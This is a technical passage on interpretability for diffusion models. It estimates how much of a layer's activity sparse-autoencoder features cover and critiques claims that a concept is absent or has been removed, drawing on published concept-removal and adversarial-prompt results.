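### An estimate of coverage

A dictionary describes a layer well only if it reconstructs most of the activity and people can understand the features that do the reconstructing. A rough estimate of coverage multiplies the two:

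$$C = \text{explained variance} \times \frac{\sum_{i \in I} \bar{z}_i}{\sum_{i} \bar{z}_i} .$$

Here $\bar{z}_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ over all samples, and $I$ is the set of live features that pass a stated test of interpretability. Since every decoder direction has length one, a feature's activation equals the length of its contribution to the reconstruction.

The second factor, the share of total activation that interpretable features carry, can differ greatly from the share of features that pass. Suppose 80 of 100 live features are interpretable, but the other 20 each fire ten times as often at the same strength. The interpretable features carry only $80/(80 + 200)$, or 29%, of the activation. Dense features could easily cause such a gap, so coverage is worth calculating both with and without those that only track timestep or position.

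For mid.0 in SDXL Turbo, the dictionary with 5,120 features and $k = 10$ explains 58.8% of the variance and has no dead features. Nobody has measured how much of the activation its interpretable features carry, so the shares below are assumptions:

| Assumed interpretable share of activation | Coverage | Reconstructed by uninterpretable features | Not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 24% | 41% |
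| 90% | 53% | 6% | 41% |

Two small samples in the appendix of Surkov and colleagues' paper make these values plausible. One contains the first six and last six features in the dictionary, which the researchers regard as effectively random. Seven of these 12 features (58%) have example prompts with an obvious common subject, such as kitchens, ceiling fans or car dashboards, but with so few features the true share could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%. The second sample contains the nine most active features for a prompt about a sloth in a tuxedo, and the researchers could describe eight of them (89%). Neither sample measures the share of activation, but the second comes closer because it selects features by how active they are.

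Even if every feature were interpretable, coverage would be at most 59%. A larger $k$ would raise this limit but might add weaker activations that are harder to understand. The estimate applies only to the update from mid.0, which is one of 11 blocks that use the prompt, and seven of those blocks have no dictionary.

The formula has no term for dead features because they never activate. They matter only if their being dead makes the reconstruction worse, and sometimes it hardly does. Shabalin and colleagues' dictionaries on raw Flux activations had over 99% dead features but explained more than 60% of the variance, and the live features seemed interpretable. If all the live features were interpretable, coverage would be higher than the maximum for mid.0, which has no dead features.

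This result shows a weakness in the coverage estimate. A dictionary can cover the few dozen directions that account for most of the variance in Flux's activations but miss thousands of lower-variance directions that may represent content such as hats and faces. Calculating coverage on whitened activations would avoid this problem.

The estimate is also approximate because variance depends on squared activations and because features overlap. If two features point at right angles, and the means and standard deviations of their activations are both in a 3:1 ratio, the first carries 75% of the activation but 90% of the variance. A more accurate method would reconstruct the model's activations from the interpretable features alone and measure the explained variance directly.

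### Claims that a concept is absent or removed

A concept may be present in a layer even when its feature is inactive. In mid.0, the reconstruction misses 41% of the variance, which could easily include a harp that accounted for 0.1%. The feature might also have had the eleventh-largest activation, when the autoencoder keeps only the ten largest.

The sensitivity results allow a rough calculation for down.2.1. Suppose a concept appears in 10% of images, and its feature fires on 60% of the images with the concept and 6% of the others. After the feature stays silent, the chance that the concept is present is

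$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.94} \approx 4.5\% .$$

If no feature responds to a concept, the probability that the model represents it falls by only about half. Researchers could make a stronger case for absence by training a classifier to detect the concept from the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$. If the classifier did better than chance, the dictionary would be missing part of the concept. If it failed, the concept could still be there in a form it couldn't detect, but the claim of absence would be more credible.

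Incomplete reconstruction also weakens claims that a concept has been removed. When Cywiński and Deja remove a concept, they change the selected features and then add the SAE's reconstruction error back to preserve the rest of the picture. The variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct, 18% in the object block and 20% in the style block, is therefore left unchanged, along with any information about the concept that it contains. Other blocks can also supply the concept.

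The researchers therefore tested the finished images. After they removed an object, a classifier no longer recognised it in 84.2% of the images made from prompts for that object. It still recognised the object in the other 15.8%, compared with about 5% expected from random guesses among 20 objects. For styles, the removal rate was 96.8%.

Removal works much less well on concepts missing from the SAE's training data. In a separate test, an SAE trained on only 25 of the 50 styles removed those styles in 99.8% of images, but the other styles in only 51%. Removing a style outside the training data also did more damage to the styles that should have stayed. The classifier still recognised them in 67.4% of images, compared with 99.2% when the removed style was in the training data. The styles outside the training data presumably had no features of their own, so the method used the closest existing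 features.

Finally, the team tried to bring removed concepts back with adversarial prompts, which an algorithm adjusted over 40 rounds. Styles mostly stayed removed, but the measured success rate for object removal fell sharply. The researchers attribute this drop to the classifier, whose guesses they say become largely random when the object is gone and nothing replaces it. A single match counts as a successful attack, and 40 independent random guesses among 20 objects would include the right one 87% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{40}$), which supports their explanation. The images' CLIP similarity to the name of the removed object also barely rose, from 0.233 before the attack to 0.240 after it. Comparing these values with those for images that never contained the object would show whether 0.240 is low enough to call it absent.
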